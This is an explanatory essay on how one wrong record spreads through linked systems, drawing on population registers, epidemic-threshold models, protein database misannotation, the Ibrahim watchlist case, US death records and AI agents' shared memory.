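# How one bad record propagates through systems that share state

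## What is shared state, and what counts as a bad record?

Governments, banks and other large organisations rely on stored records about people and things, and they increasingly read one another's records instead of collecting their own. A tax office gets an address from the population register, and a lender looks up a debt in a credit file. More recently, software agents built on language models have started to read notes that other agents wrote. Sharing records saves a great deal of work, but it also lets one wrong entry reach offices and programs that never handled the evidence behind it.

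A *record* is a stored statement that a system treats as true, such as a date of death, a debt or a remembered fact about a customer. *Shared state* is stored information that more than one system reads and at least one of them can change. A population register is shared state, but a printed almanac on every desk is not, because no reader can alter what the others see.

### A death entered against the wrong number

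Suppose Maria Jansen dies on 3 March. A clerk at the registry office enters the death in the population register but mistypes one digit of Jansen's personal number, and the mistyped number belongs to Ruth Bakker, who is alive. The register now lists Bakker as dead. That night the state pension system reads the register and stops her pension. Her bank, which receives death notices from the register, copies the date of death into its own customer file. A week later a program at the bank computes a fraud-risk score for every account. Bakker's score is high because her account shows grocery purchases after her recorded date of death.

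The two women are invented, but the connections between the systems are real, and registers have recorded living people as dead. *Databases* (Munnichs, Schuijff and Besters, 2012), a study for a Dutch technology-assessment institute, describes the Municipal Personal Records Database, which hundreds of Dutch organisations use. When somebody dies, the database notifies the Social Insurance Bank, which pays state pensions, and the bank stops the payments.

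The population register in this story is a *source register*, the store that others are told to treat as authoritative for a given fact. European officials call this kind of register a base registry. The European Commission's *Updated Guidelines on Access to Base Registries* quote the standard definition, a "trusted and authoritative source of information" that others can and should reuse, and that one organisation is accountable for collecting, updating and preserving.

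The date in the bank's customer file is a *copy*, the same record held in another store. The risk score is a *derived record*, a new record computed, summarised or inferred from earlier ones. The original statement may no longer be visible in a derived record. Bakker's score is a number, so a bank employee who looks at it sees no date of death to question. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, treats credit scores as the output of a statistical analysis rather than as somebody's opinion, so the organisation has to make sure that the underlying data is accurate.

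Unlike the bank, the pension system reads the date from the register each time and keeps no copy. Some governments build their data exchange around this kind of live reading. X-Road's *once only principle* describes how an authority requests data directly from the authoritative source while each organisation keeps control of its own systems. Once the clerk fixes the mistake, the pension system's next reading will be right, but the bank's copy will stay wrong until somebody changes it. However, the decision to stop the pension is itself a record derived from the bad one, and correcting the register does not by itself restart the payments.

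### Why systems share records

Governments usually share records for the convenience of citizens. Under what the European Commission calls the once-only principle, public administrations reuse what people have already told them, and base registries make that possible. *iGovernment* (Prins, Broeders and colleagues, 2011), a report for the Dutch government's scientific council, explains that everyone who applies for a benefit in the Netherlands has a Digital Client Dossier. Local government and two national social-insurance bodies share the dossier so that applicants give their details once.

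Accuracy is a second reason, and here the gain is less simple than it looks. Take five offices that each ask a person for the same fact, and let each get it wrong one time in a hundred, independently. The chance that at least one office holds a wrong version is about 4.9 per cent, and the chance that all five do is one in ten billion. Now let the five offices read one register with the same error rate. The chance of any error falls to 1 per cent, but whenever there is one, all five offices have it. The average number of wrong readings is the same in both cases. Sharing has gathered them into rarer events that hit everywhere at once. (A register with its own staff and procedures may well have a lower error rate than five busy counters, and then sharing wins on the average too.)

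When offices collect facts separately, a mismatch between two files can reveal an error. Sharing state removes this check, because files that all derive from one entry agree even if that entry is wrong. Bakker's pension office and her bank both list her as dead, but their records come from the same clerk's entry, so they are not independent evidence of her death.

Rules differ on how much a reader should check. The ICO considers it usually reasonable to assume that a reliable or well-known organisation has supplied accurate information, but it expects a second check where an error could have serious consequences or where common sense suggests a mistake. New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner sets out a principle that an agency must take reasonable steps to check that personal information is accurate and up to date before using or disclosing it. Dutch public bodies, by contrast,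 must take personal details from the municipal database, according to Munnichs and colleagues, and a person gets the state pension only if the data there shows that he or she qualifies. A pension official who doubted that Bakker was dead would have little freedom to act on that doubt.

Sharing data also makes it less clear who is accountable for errors. The European definition makes one organisation responsible for each base registry, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for what others make from the registry's data. Prins and colleagues found that Dutch public bodies with very different tasks used the same pooled information, and that nobody knew precisely who was responsible for its accuracy. They cite a study by the City of Amsterdam, which found errors in 7.3 per cent of the addresses in its part of the database. The city could not establish how many of these were mistakes and how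 many came from fraud.

### Four ways for a record to be bad

Some records are false when written. For example, a clerk types 3 May instead of 3 March, or an AI agent concludes from one failed attempt that a piece of software never works. These are the clearest cases of inaccurate data, which British law, applied by the ICO, defines as data that is "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact".

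Other records were once true but have gone stale. The ICO gives the example of a person who moves from London to Manchester. A record that she currently lives in London is now wrong, but a record that she once lived there is still accurate. Whether a record goes stale therefore depends on what it states, and adding a date can be enough to prevent it. AI agents have the same problem. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey, describes a personal assistant that sends a birthday card to a user's former partner at an old address because nothing in its store marks which address is later.

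A record can also be true of someone but attached to the wrong person. Jansen died on 3 March, but the date was entered for Bakker. This kind of mistake tends to leave a second error in the right person's entry. Jansen's entry still shows her as alive, so her pension keeps arriving. Deleting the date from Bakker's entry doesn't fix that, so someone also has to work out who died and correct her entry.

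Finally, a record may be planted, meaning that someone writes it, or gets it written, to mislead whoever reads it later. Planting describes where a record came from, while the other categories describe how its statement fits the world, so they can overlap. Prins and colleagues recount the case of Ron Kowsoleea, a Dutchman whose name a criminal gave as his own. Police and other government databases then flagged Kowsoleea as an offender, and officers raided his house and arrested him at Schiphol Airport. The officers who made the entries recorded real offences in good faith, but under the wrong person's name because the criminal had deliberately lied.

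Most experiments on AI agents use planted records, and the rates of spread they measure may not hold for ordinary mistakes. A mistyped digit is random, but someone who plants a record can word it so that a search will find it and a reader will believe it, and can try again if the first attempt fails.

A record of a mistake, however, is not a bad record. The ICO accepts that a hospital may keep a wrong diagnosis on file after doctors have corrected it, provided the file makes clear that it was wrong, because the diagnosis explains the patient's treatment. The registry could likewise keep a line stating that a clerk entered a death against Bakker's number and later withdrew it. That line is accurate, and it becomes dangerous only if another system copies the part about the death and omits the withdrawal.

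### When the rule is at fault

True records can produce a false one if a system matches them wrongly. Suppose the clerk had typed Jansen's number correctly and the register had sent the bank a true notice. If the bank matches notices to customers by surname and date of birth, and it has another customer called Jansen who was born on the same day, it will mark a living customer as dead.

Munnichs and colleagues report a similar worry about the Dutch electronic child record, a file on every child's health, development and family circumstances. In one scheme, a program sorted children into yellow, orange and red risk groups using facts such as divorced parents or unemployment. A child could be given the wrong colour even if all the facts in the record were correct. Estimates at the time put the number of possible problem children in the Rotterdam area at 30,000, about a fifth of the young people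 there, which would be too many for youth workers to follow up.

In principle, you can tell the two faults apart by correcting the inputs and running the rule again. If the output is then right, a bad record was to blame; otherwise, the rule was. The repair has to correct whichever was at fault. Deleting the false death of the second Jansen is only a temporary fix, because the bank's rule will produce it again the next time it runs. Some benefit agencies have run faulty rules on very large numbers of people.

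### Staying, spreading and coming back

Three things can happen to Bakker's date of death after the clerk enters it. One is *persistence*, in which the original bad record stays in the register and systems go on reading it. Each month, the pension system reads the record and withholds the payment. The harm continues even if no system creates another record of the death.

*Propagation* means that the bad record leads to copies or derived records, elsewhere or later, such as the bank's copy and the risk score. If the bank reports the score to a fraud database and an insurer raises a premium because of it, that adds two more records, neither of which mentions a death.

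The third is *re-entry*, in which a removed record comes back from a copy or another supplier. Say the bank passed its customer file to a credit bureau before the registry found the error. The registry corrects the register and the bank deletes the date. The bureau's regular update at the end of the month still contains the date of death, and the bank's system uses it to fill in what looks like a missing field. Credit law calls this reinsertion. To Bakker, it looks as though nobody fixed anything, although the registry and the bank both did what she asked.

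A store can show any of these without the others. A forgotten file that nobody copies has only persistence. A register that a clerk corrects within the hour may have little persistence but a lot of propagation, if the nightly messages went out before the correction.

### How AI agents come to share records

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its context is everything it receives for one reply, including instructions, the conversation so far and any documents, and the context has a limited size. An agent is a language model connected to software that runs tools for it. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (LLMs are large language models). A tool may be a database query, a web search or a command that sends an email. The model outputs a request for a tool, the software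 runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model picks the next step.

By default, an agent keeps nothing after a job ends. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the documentation for its hosted agents, states that each session begins with a fresh context and whatever the agent built up disappears when the session ends. Retrieval and memory are ways around this limit.

*Retrieval* selects stored text and places it in the model's input. A common method converts each stored passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. The software converts the current question in the same way, finds the nearest passages and adds them to the input. This can happen before the model starts, or the agent can search as it works. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) stresses that stored memory affects behaviour through this step and not through changes to the model's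 weights, the numbers it learned in training. A bad record therefore has no effect until a search retrieves it.

In the classic form of retrieval the agent reads from a fixed collection, such as a company's manuals, and adds nothing to it. *Agent memory* is a store that the agent also writes to after a task and reads from before a later one. The line between the two has blurred, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, acknowledge, but the writing is what matters for bad records. Their survey describes the cycle with a few symbols. Lightly simplified, at step $t$ the agent has an observation $o_t$, a task $Q$ and a memory $M_t$, and then:

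$$m_t = R(M_t, o_t, Q), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, Q), \qquad M_{t+1} = E(F(M_t, \phi_t)).$$

Retrieval $R$ pulls a few relevant entries $m_t$ out of memory, and the model $\pi$ uses them to choose an action $a_t$. The work produces material $\phi_t$, such as tool results, reasoning and feedback. A formation step $F$ selects what seems worth keeping, and an evolution step $E$ merges it with the older entries, resolves conflicts and discards some entries. A bad entry can therefore pass through the three equations from $M_t$ into $m_t$, then into the action, then into $\phi_t$, and back into memory in $M_{t+1}$, possibly in different words. *Write-back* is when an agent stores conclusions that rest on what it retrieved. Du warns of the same loop that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream".

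*The Future is Agentic* (Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo, 2026) describes a shopping assistant in which several agents divide the work of planning a child's birthday party. One component fetches the customer's history and stated requirements, such as gluten-free food. Specialised agents then look for cakes, decorations and party favours, another agent checks that the choices fit together, and a last one ranks and presents them. If the fetched history is stale, the later agents still start from it.

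The agents in such a pipeline may also read and write one shared store, and commercial products now support this. According to Anthropic's documentation, a developer can attach up to eight memory stores to a session, each read-only or writable, and what one session writes appears in the others that share the store. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* describes a workplace chat assistant that can save a decision in one public channel and recall it when somebody asks in another. Anyone in a channel can correct the assistant's memory or introduce an error into it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a feature called dreaming, which reviews past sessions and stores on a schedule and extracts patterns from them, so it routinely produces derived records.

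Bakker's bank could run two such agents on one store. Her card stops working and she writes to customer service. The first agent retrieves her file, finds a date of death, declines to help and saves a note that someone is impersonating a deceased customer. The second agent, which drafts fraud reports, retrieves the note the next morning and writes a report on her. Neither the note nor the report mentions the population register, and both stay unchanged when the clerk corrects the digit there.

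## What decides how far one wrong record spreads?

How far a bad record spreads depends on which systems import from which, and on how often somebody corrects each copy. We can show the imports as a directed graph, where each point is a system and an arrow runs from each system to any system it imports records from. In Ruth Bakker's case, arrows run from the pension system and the bank to the population register, from the credit bureau and the fraud database to the bank, and from the insurer to the fraud database.

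Errors travel against the arrows, from supplier to importer. A system is downstream of the register if you can get from it to the register by following arrows, through any number of steps. The reach of an error is everything downstream of the system where it starts. The wrong date of death can reach all five of the other systems, though only two of them import from the register directly. An error that starts in the fraud database can reach only the insurer. (Reach is an upper limit. A system that imports nothing but addresses will never receive a date of death.)

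A correction to the register reaches a copy, such as the one at Bakker's bank, only when the holder refreshes it. If the fraud database refreshes an hour before the bank does, it picks up the old data again and keeps it until its next refresh. If every system refreshes once a night, the correction moves at least one step along the chain each night, even in the worst order, and reaches the insurer by the third night.

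That calculation assumes the chain has an end. The chain has no end when a record can re-enter a system it came from, as it can with Bakker's bank and the credit bureau, which import from each other.

### When an error dies out

Epidemiology has a standard model for how long an infection lasts on a network. Each member is either infected or healthy. An infected member passes the infection to each neighbour with one probability and recovers with another. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues studied this model with computer viruses in mind in *Epidemic thresholds in real networks* (2008). Applying it to records here is only an illustration, and the probabilities are invented rather than taken from a real register.

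Time runs in periods, say weeks. In each period, a clean system imports the bad record with probability $b$ from each supplier that holds it. A system that holds the bad record gets rid of it with probability $c$, and can import it again later. The adjacency matrix $A$ is a table of the arrows, in which $A_{ij}$ is 1 if system $i$ imports from system $j$ and 0 otherwise. Write $p_i(t)$ for the probability that system $i$ holds the bad record in period $t$. While the bad record is still rare,

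$$p_i(t+1) \approx (1-c)\,p_i(t) + b\sum_j A_{ij}\,p_j(t).$$

The first term is the chance that system $i$ already had the bad record and nobody corrected it. The second adds up the chances of importing it from each supplier. Over many periods, the long-run growth factor per period is $1-c+b\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $A$. (An eigenvalue is a number by which a matrix scales some pattern of values without changing its proportions.) The error shrinks if this factor is below 1, which means

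$$\frac{b}{c} < \frac{1}{\lambda_1}.$$

The right-hand side is called the epidemic threshold. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) defines it as the value below which an epidemic dies out exponentially and above which it persists and can break out across the network.

The first half of that definition is firmer than the second because the derivation treats the systems as independent, although in practice a system's suppliers tend to be wrong at the same time as it is. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* (2014) explains that without this assumption, the true threshold is at least $1/\lambda_1$ and may be higher, including for directed graphs. An error below $1/\lambda_1$ will die out quickly, but one above it may or may not persist.

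### Five systems that import from one another

If five agencies each import from the other four and all have the same probability of holding the bad record, the sum over an agency's suppliers is four times that probability. The largest eigenvalue is therefore 4, and the threshold is 1/4. *Spectral properties of complex networks* (2018) gives the general rule that the largest eigenvalue is $N-1$ for $N$ fully connected members.

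If $b$ is 0.2 and $c$ is 0.5, the ratio is 0.4, which is above the threshold, so the error can persist even though every bad copy has an even chance of correction in each period. A bad copy lasts two periods on average and produces up to 0.8 new copies in each (four importers at 0.2 each), so it leaves about 1.6 successors while the error is rare.

With only five agencies, the error will eventually clear by chance, when all the remaining copies happen to be corrected in the same period. If all five start with the bad record, and a corrected agency can import it again from the next period on, the calculated average time until all five are clean is about 12 periods. It would be about 4 if the agencies stopped importing from one another. So "persists" here means that the error lasts about three times as long, not forever. It lasts longer in larger networks and when corrections are slower.

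The agencies could get below the threshold by correcting more than 80 per cent of bad copies per period, which might be expensive. They could also import less. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* shows that when every member of a network has the same number of neighbours, that number is the largest eigenvalue. If each agency imports from two others instead of four, and each supplies two, the eigenvalue falls to 2 and the threshold rises to 0.5. The ratio of 0.4 is then below the threshold, even though the agencies correct records no faster than before.

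### A one-way tree

In another case, a national register supplies four agencies, and each agency supplies three local offices. No system imports in the other direction. This network has 17 systems, many more than in the first case, but its largest eigenvalue is 0.

Counting the routes an error can take shows why. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) describes the expected number of infections from one initial case, near the threshold, as a sum over all the walks an infection could take through the network. Among the five agencies, an error has 4 routes of one step, 16 of two steps, 64 of three, and so on. Weighting each step by the ratio 0.4 gives 1.6, then 2.56, then about 4.1, so the sum grows without limit. In the tree, an error in the register has 4 routes of one step, 12 of two steps and none longer, so the sum is finite for any value of $b/c$.

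Once the clerk corrects the register, two rounds of refreshes in any order clear the error from the whole tree. Both the correction and the refreshes are needed, because an uncorrected register keeps supplying the error, and an office that never refreshes keeps its bad copy indefinitely, with or without a loop.

Loops make errors persist because a system that has removed a bad record can receive it again. A network of two systems that import from each other has an eigenvalue of 1, as does a one-way ring of any length. A single AI agent can also form a loop by writing back to the records it reads.

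How long an error lasts is therefore separate from how far it spreads. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* notes that highly connected hubs make epidemics easier to sustain, but that applies to networks where links run both ways. A register that supplies a thousand systems and imports from none of them adds nothing to the eigenvalue, so a correction can still clear an error there even though the error spreads very widely.

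### Labels that proteins inherit

The best-studied real case comes from biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its sequence is their order. Laboratories can read sequences much faster than they can test what the proteins do, so software compares each new sequence with those already in a database and gives it the functional label of a similar one.

*Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* (2005) distinguishes two ways that copying a label from a similar protein can go wrong. The similar protein may do a different job, or its own label may already be wrong. The second kind of error can repeat, because the newly labelled sequence joins the database and later sequences inherit its label.

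Gilks, Audit and colleagues (2005), in *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*, call the results "chains of misannotation". In 2002 they had applied a probabilistic model of such chains to one simple database, and the 2005 paper extends it to databases arranged in a hierarchy. The model assumes that labels come from copying between similar sequences, not from experiments. According to Bell, Collison and Lord (2013), in *Can inferred provenance and its visualisation be used to detect erroneous annotation?*, the models in this line of work imply that accuracy declines as a database grows.

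A stripped-down calculation shows how that can happen. Start with $n_0$ entries that are all correct. Each new entry copies the label of a randomly chosen older one, and each act of copying has a probability $m$ of turning a right label into a wrong one. Wrong labels never become right by accident, and nobody corrects anything. A new entry is then right only if its source was right and the copying also worked, so new entries are on average slightly worse than the database they join. By the time the database has $n$ entries, the expected share of correct labels is roughly

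$$\left(\frac{n_0}{n}\right)^{m}.$$

With $m$ at 0.05, about 79 per cent of labels are correct after the database has grown a hundredfold, and about 63 per cent after ten-thousandfold growth. The errors last because the correction rate is zero. Copying does not become less accurate as the database grows, and the entries form no loops, since each is copied once from an older one.

### How many labels are wrong?

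Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured the problem using 37 families of enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) whose functions scientists already knew in detail. They took 7,255 sequences that four databases had assigned to these families and checked whether each had the sequence patterns and particular amino acids that its supposed function requires.

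In Swiss-Prot, where human curators review the entries, the error rate was close to zero for most families. In the other three databases, GenBank NR, TrEMBL and KEGG, software assigns most of the labels. Average error rates there ranged from 5 to 63 per cent across the six superfamilies (groups of related families) in the study. For 10 of the 37 families, more than 80 per cent of the labels in at least one database were wrong. The study's checks seem reliable, because when laboratories later tested 27 of the proteins, the results matched its findings in 26 cases.

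Curation probably explains much of this difference, but perhaps not all of it. Schnoes and colleagues point out that Swiss-Prot over-represents the proteins that biologists know most about. They also chose superfamilies in which proteins with similar sequences have different functions. Copying is riskier than usual in these superfamilies, so the study's rates don't apply to proteins in general.

Essentially none of the sequences from these families submitted to NR in 1993 had a wrong label, but about 40 per cent of those submitted in 2005 did. Propagation is a likely cause. When Schnoes and colleagues mapped similar sequences by date, they found isolated errors in the early years, then similar sequences with the same wrong labels in later years. One protein is labelled "mandelate racemase" although its sequence points to a different enzyme, and 11 very similar proteins carry the same label.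 This evidence is indirect, because NR doesn't record enough to show which labels were copied from which entries.

Spelling mistakes are better tracers of copying. Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis (2015), in *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction*, found 99 protein entries with the word "Putaitve" instead of "Putative". People are unlikely to have made the same slip independently so many times. They also traced a more serious error. In May 2010, a database released an entry that described a fungal protein as a fusion of two parts, one of them the enzyme aconitase, although expression data showed no sign of the second part. By April 2014, four entries for related proteins in other fungi also described them as aconitases.

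Two later studies used different methods to estimate the scale of the problem. Rembeza and Engqvist (2021), in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, tested 122 sequences from a single class of enzymes in the laboratory and inferred that at least 78 per cent of the sequences in that class may have the wrong label. Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022), in *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*, compared 10.6 million bacterial protein records with proteins whose function had been confirmed by experiment. For 19 per cent of the records, even the closest confirmed protein with the same label had less than 35 per cent of its sequence in common. Those labels are weakly supported, though some may be right. Neither figure shows whether the rates that Schnoes and colleagues found have since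 risen or fallen, but both suggest that the problem outlasted their 2005 data.

### Why the wrong labels stay

Protein databases have a very low $c$ in the infection model. Schnoes and colleagues rechecked a random sample of 111 wrongly labelled sequences in NR some time after first downloading them. They found that 96 per cent still had the same label and only three had been corrected. NR serves partly as an archive of what scientists submitted, so its staff usually cannot correct a label themselves.

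Refreshing works for only some copies. Goudey and colleagues report that when one record directly generates another within the same family of databases, an update to the first typically reaches the second in the same release. A label copied from one sequence to another because the two are similar often gets no such update, because the databases don't explicitly record the link between them. For example, they still found the misspelling "Putaitve" in 83 GenBank records and 46 records in RefSeq, a related database, even though curators had fixed many of the early entries.

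Bell and colleagues tracked individual sentences through successive releases of UniProtKB, which combines Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL. They found 8,355 sentences that had disappeared from the entry where they first occurred but remained in others. Of the 122 they examined, about 30 per cent were erroneous and 35 per cent were inconsistent, for example because someone had fixed the grammar in only one place. One sentence gave a protein a role in making lipopolysaccharides, large molecules of fat and sugar. Curators replaced it in the original entry with a warning that this had been an early belief, but a second entry kept the sentence for another ten releases (three years).

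Labels can also loop between databases. TrEMBL's software can generate labels from Swiss-Prot entries, but Bell and colleagues found 8,649 sentences that appeared first in TrEMBL and later in Swiss-Prot. Curators should have reviewed these before they entered Swiss-Prot, and some may have been written by hand, since people seem to have annotated part of TrEMBL manually for about two years. A wrong label that passed this review could still return to TrEMBL with the authority of a curated source.

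### What the models leave out

In both the infection model and the copying calculation, a wrong record stays the same as it spreads. Real labels change as they spread, and sometimes the change makes them wrong. Of the errors that Schnoes and colleagues found in NR, 85 per cent were labels more specific than the evidence supported. They also describe a label, "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme", that began as the name of a broad group of related proteins. Without the word "domain" or "superfamily", it seems to describe one enzyme that does both jobs, and no such enzyme exists in that superfamily. Correcting the source would not fix this error, because the source was right.

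The infection model also gives every importer the same probability of accepting a bad record, whatever the evidence for it. Importers that weigh the evidence can accept fewer bad records. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences* describes a method that calculates how likely each label is to be correct, so that software can decline to pass on the doubtful ones. At its highest confidence level, the method labelled 96 per cent of a set of known enzymes with an error rate of 0.2 per cent, half the rate from copying the closest match. The test treated the existing labels as correct, so it measured errors from bad matches but not errors inherited from those labels.

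Weighing evidence can also backfire once an error has spread. A common way to find errors, reviewed by Goudey and colleagues, is to look for records that disagree with otherwise similar ones. This works while bad records are rare, but if most of the similar records contain the same copied mistake, the correct one looks like the error.

Corrections can be wrong too, whereas in the infection model they always turn a bad record into a good one. Suppose the clerk moves Jansen's death from Bakker's number to a third woman's. The new error has the same reach as the old one, and frequent refreshes will spread it faster. Bell and colleagues counted 15,587 sentences in UniProtKB that disappeared from an entry and later returned to it, which they read as a sign of conflicting evidence. A correction can also be right for the source but wrong for a copy. If curators withdraw a statement about where a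 gene is active in one organism, but the same statement is true of a similar gene in another, sending the deletion to every copy would remove a true record.

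## How does a wrong entry travel through linked government registers?

A lawsuit over American terrorist watchlists produced an unusually detailed public account of how one wrong entry moved through government databases. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian architect, was studying for a doctorate at Stanford University when police arrested her at an airport in January 2005. A year later she sued the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies. After a trial in December 2013, Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (2014). The account has gaps because the government withheld classified material, but it dates most of the steps and names the databases.

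### A form filled in backwards

In November 2004 Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent in San Jose, filled in a form to nominate Ibrahim for several watchlists. A tick beside a list meant that the person should *not* go on it, but Kelley thought it meant the opposite. He wanted Ibrahim on the State Department's list for visa decisions, a list for extra screening at airports, and the lists the United States sends to Canada and Australia. Instead, the form put her on the no-fly list and in a border-inspection database. Kelley learned of the mistake only in September 2013, when he gave evidence for the lawsuit.

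The form fed the Terrorist Screening Database, which the government set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to combine its information on suspects. For each person, the database specifies which other lists should receive the name, and software exports it to them. A separate classified database holds the information that is supposed to justify the entry, so the other lists receive the conclusion that someone is a suspect without most of the evidence for it.

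On 2 January 2005, Ibrahim arrived at San Francisco airport to fly to a conference in Hawaii. She was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair. The airline could not let her board because she was on the no-fly list, which nobody had told her because the government does not notify the people it lists. Airline staff called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. An official then told her that her name was off the no-fly list, and she flew the next day.

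If the no-fly list had been the only list, the error would have ended there, less than two months after it began. But Ibrahim stayed in the central database, on the visa list and on the extra-screening list. Kelley's ticks on the form had excluded her from the last two, and the order doesn't explain how she got onto them.

### A decision based on the existence of a file

On 3 January, the day after the arrest, a visa official at the State Department e-mailed a colleague about a stack of visas, including Ibrahim's, that were waiting to be revoked. Each case was based on an entry from the FBI office whose form Kelley had used. The official wrote that the cases contained "virtually no derogatory information". To learn the basis for each entry, the department's officials would have had to contact each FBI agent separately. They didn't have time, so they would treat the opening of an investigation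 as a sign that a person might be ineligible.

The department revoked Ibrahim's visa on 31 January. A week later, an official told the US embassy in Kuala Lumpur that she would probably qualify for a new one, and that the idea was to revoke first and resolve the issues when she reapplied. In the meantime, the department added its own record to the visa list, warning consular officers that she might be inadmissible. This derived record would stay there whatever happened to the FBI's entry. Ibrahim learned of the revocation in March, when she could not board a flight back to the United States.

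The wrongly ticked boxes may not have caused the visa revocation. The e-mail points to the investigation itself and doesn't mention the no-fly list. Kelley had also meant to put Ibrahim on the visa list, so a correctly completed form might have led to the same revocation. Alsup included the revocation among the "suspicious adverse effects" that followed the mistake, but he did not find that the form had caused it.

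Over the next few years, Ibrahim's status kept changing:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2005 | She comes off the extra-screening list. Around the same time, her name goes onto the Canadian and Australian lists. |
| September 2006 | She comes off the central database, seven months after an agent asked for her removal from every list because the case was closed and showed no link to terrorism. |
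| March 2007 | She goes back into the central database. |
| May 2007 | She comes off it again. |
| October 2009 | She goes back in under a secret exception to the usual standard of suspicion. The database exports her details to the visa list and a border database. |

The trial produced no explanation for the Canadian and Australian entries or for her relisting in 2007. The trial record also does not show whether the other lists dropped her when the central database did in 2006 and 2007. These changes look like re-entry, but without the reasons for them, we cannot tell whether an old record was restored from a copy or someone made a new decision to list her.

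Ibrahim had complained through the official channel in March 2005. A year later she received a letter stating that the agency had modified her records where a correction was warranted, without telling her whether it had found any error. Officials who review such complaints work from existing records, do no new fieldwork, and may or may not contact the agency that made the nomination. Just Security's *What the No Fly List Teaches Us About Big Data*, a commentary on the case, points out that it is unclear how such a review would detect a wrongly ticked box. Ibrahim's lawyers found the error by questioning the man who had filled in the form.

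Her entry was far from the only faulty one. Alsup cites a 2007 Justice Department audit of the central database that examined 105 records and found errors or inconsistencies in 38 per cent, all of which the normal quality checks had missed. Among records that people had complained about, 45 per cent were inaccurate, incomplete, out of date or wrongly included. (The second figure says little about the whole database, since people with a wrong entry have more reason to complain.)

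Another error surfaced on the first day of the trial. Ibrahim's eldest daughter, an American citizen, was due to testify but could not board her flight from Kuala Lumpur. Border officials had matched her to a database entry in a category that matters only for foreigners. Within six minutes they saw that she appeared to be a citizen, but they still needed to verify this and sent the airline an e-mail headed "possible no board request". They corrected her record the next day, but the trial went ahead without her testimony.

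### What the judge ordered, and what remains inference

Alsup ruled that the constitutional right to fair procedure entitled Ibrahim to a correction throughout the government's records. Correcting the central database would not have automatically removed the data it had already exported, and he saw "reason to doubt" that anyone had traced the mistake everywhere it had spread. He ordered the government to search all of its terrorist watchlists and records, and named ten of them.

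Wherever officials found a reference to the mistaken designations of 2004, they had to remove it or add a correction in the same paragraph. This requirement prevents later copies from repeating the accusation without the withdrawal. By 15 April 2014, officials also had to swear to the steps they had taken for each list. No agency could rely on what Kelley had meant to tick. If the government still wanted Ibrahim on a list, it had to nominate her again properly.

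The order establishes that a mistake on a form put Ibrahim on the no-fly list and that the government conceded she was no threat to national security, but not that the same mistake kept her out of the country afterwards. Just Security suggested that the error might be contributing to her visa troubles. But Alsup, who had read the classified evidence, said the visa refusals of 2009 and 2013 were based on different information that would justify them if accurate.

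The news organisation ProPublica inferred that the real reason was her husband, because one of the legal grounds for refusal covers the spouses of people involved in terrorism. He had done relief work in a part of the Philippines that American agencies were watching, and he denies any link to terrorist groups. According to ProPublica, in April 2014 the State Department cited both the ground about spouses and the one for people who have themselves engaged in terrorist activity. The second ground is hard to reconcile with the government's concession at the trial.

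### How a death enters the American file

Errors in today's watchlists can't be counted because the lists are secret, but the United States publishes counts of errors in its death records. The SSA Office of Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026) is an audit of the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays state pensions and disability benefits. The SSA's official source of death information is the Numident, a database with an entry for everyone who has a Social Security number. The agency uses the Numident to produce the Death Master File, which it shares with other federal agencies and outside organisations so they can match records and prevent fraud. Carey, of Federal News Network, adds that the Numident also supports E-Verify, a system for checking whether a new employee may work in the United States.

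In the early 2000s, the SSA Office of Inspector General said that about 90 per cent of death reports came from relatives, friends and funeral homes, and another 5 per cent from postal authorities and financial institutions. Those shares may well have changed since then. A 2008 audit, quoted in the local newspaper article *Social Security Provides Update* in the Cibola Citizen, found that the SSA considered reports from families and funeral homes verified and posted them at once.

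The 2026 audit describes two ways for a living person to end up in the file. An SSA employee may type the wrong Social Security number when processing a true report, as the clerk did with Ruth Bakker. Or the report itself may be wrong, whether it comes from a relative, another agency or a bank.

The SSA's own records have sometimes conflicted about who is dead. In an older audit, *OASDI Benefits Paid to Deceased Auxiliary Beneficiaries*, the inspector general estimated that 4,152 living auxiliary beneficiaries, such as workers' spouses or children, were receiving payments while the Numident showed a date of death for them. Because the payments continued, the SSA had little reason to notice the error. An outside organisation that received only the date of death would have had no sign that the SSA was still paying them.

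A register can also be missing deaths. Carey reports that the SSA had failed to transfer death records for about 1.2 million people from another internal system to the Numident. Somebody could then use a dead person's number and pass a check against the file.

### Why 0.22 per cent is a lot

The SSA posted about 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and has determined that 12,504 of them, or 0.22 per cent, were incorrect. On average, it recorded 34 living people as dead each day. The true number is probably higher, because the count includes only errors the agency has found.

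The effects on the person go well beyond the pension. The audit cites a 2019 report by the Social Security Advisory Board that lists closed bank accounts, refused credit, trouble getting a job and late tax refunds. A Dutch cost-benefit analysis of the civil registry, *Maatschappelijke kosten-batenanalyse 'Naar Betrouwbare Persoonsgegevens'*, repeats the national audit office's warning that small error percentages lead to large numbers of errors among many users.

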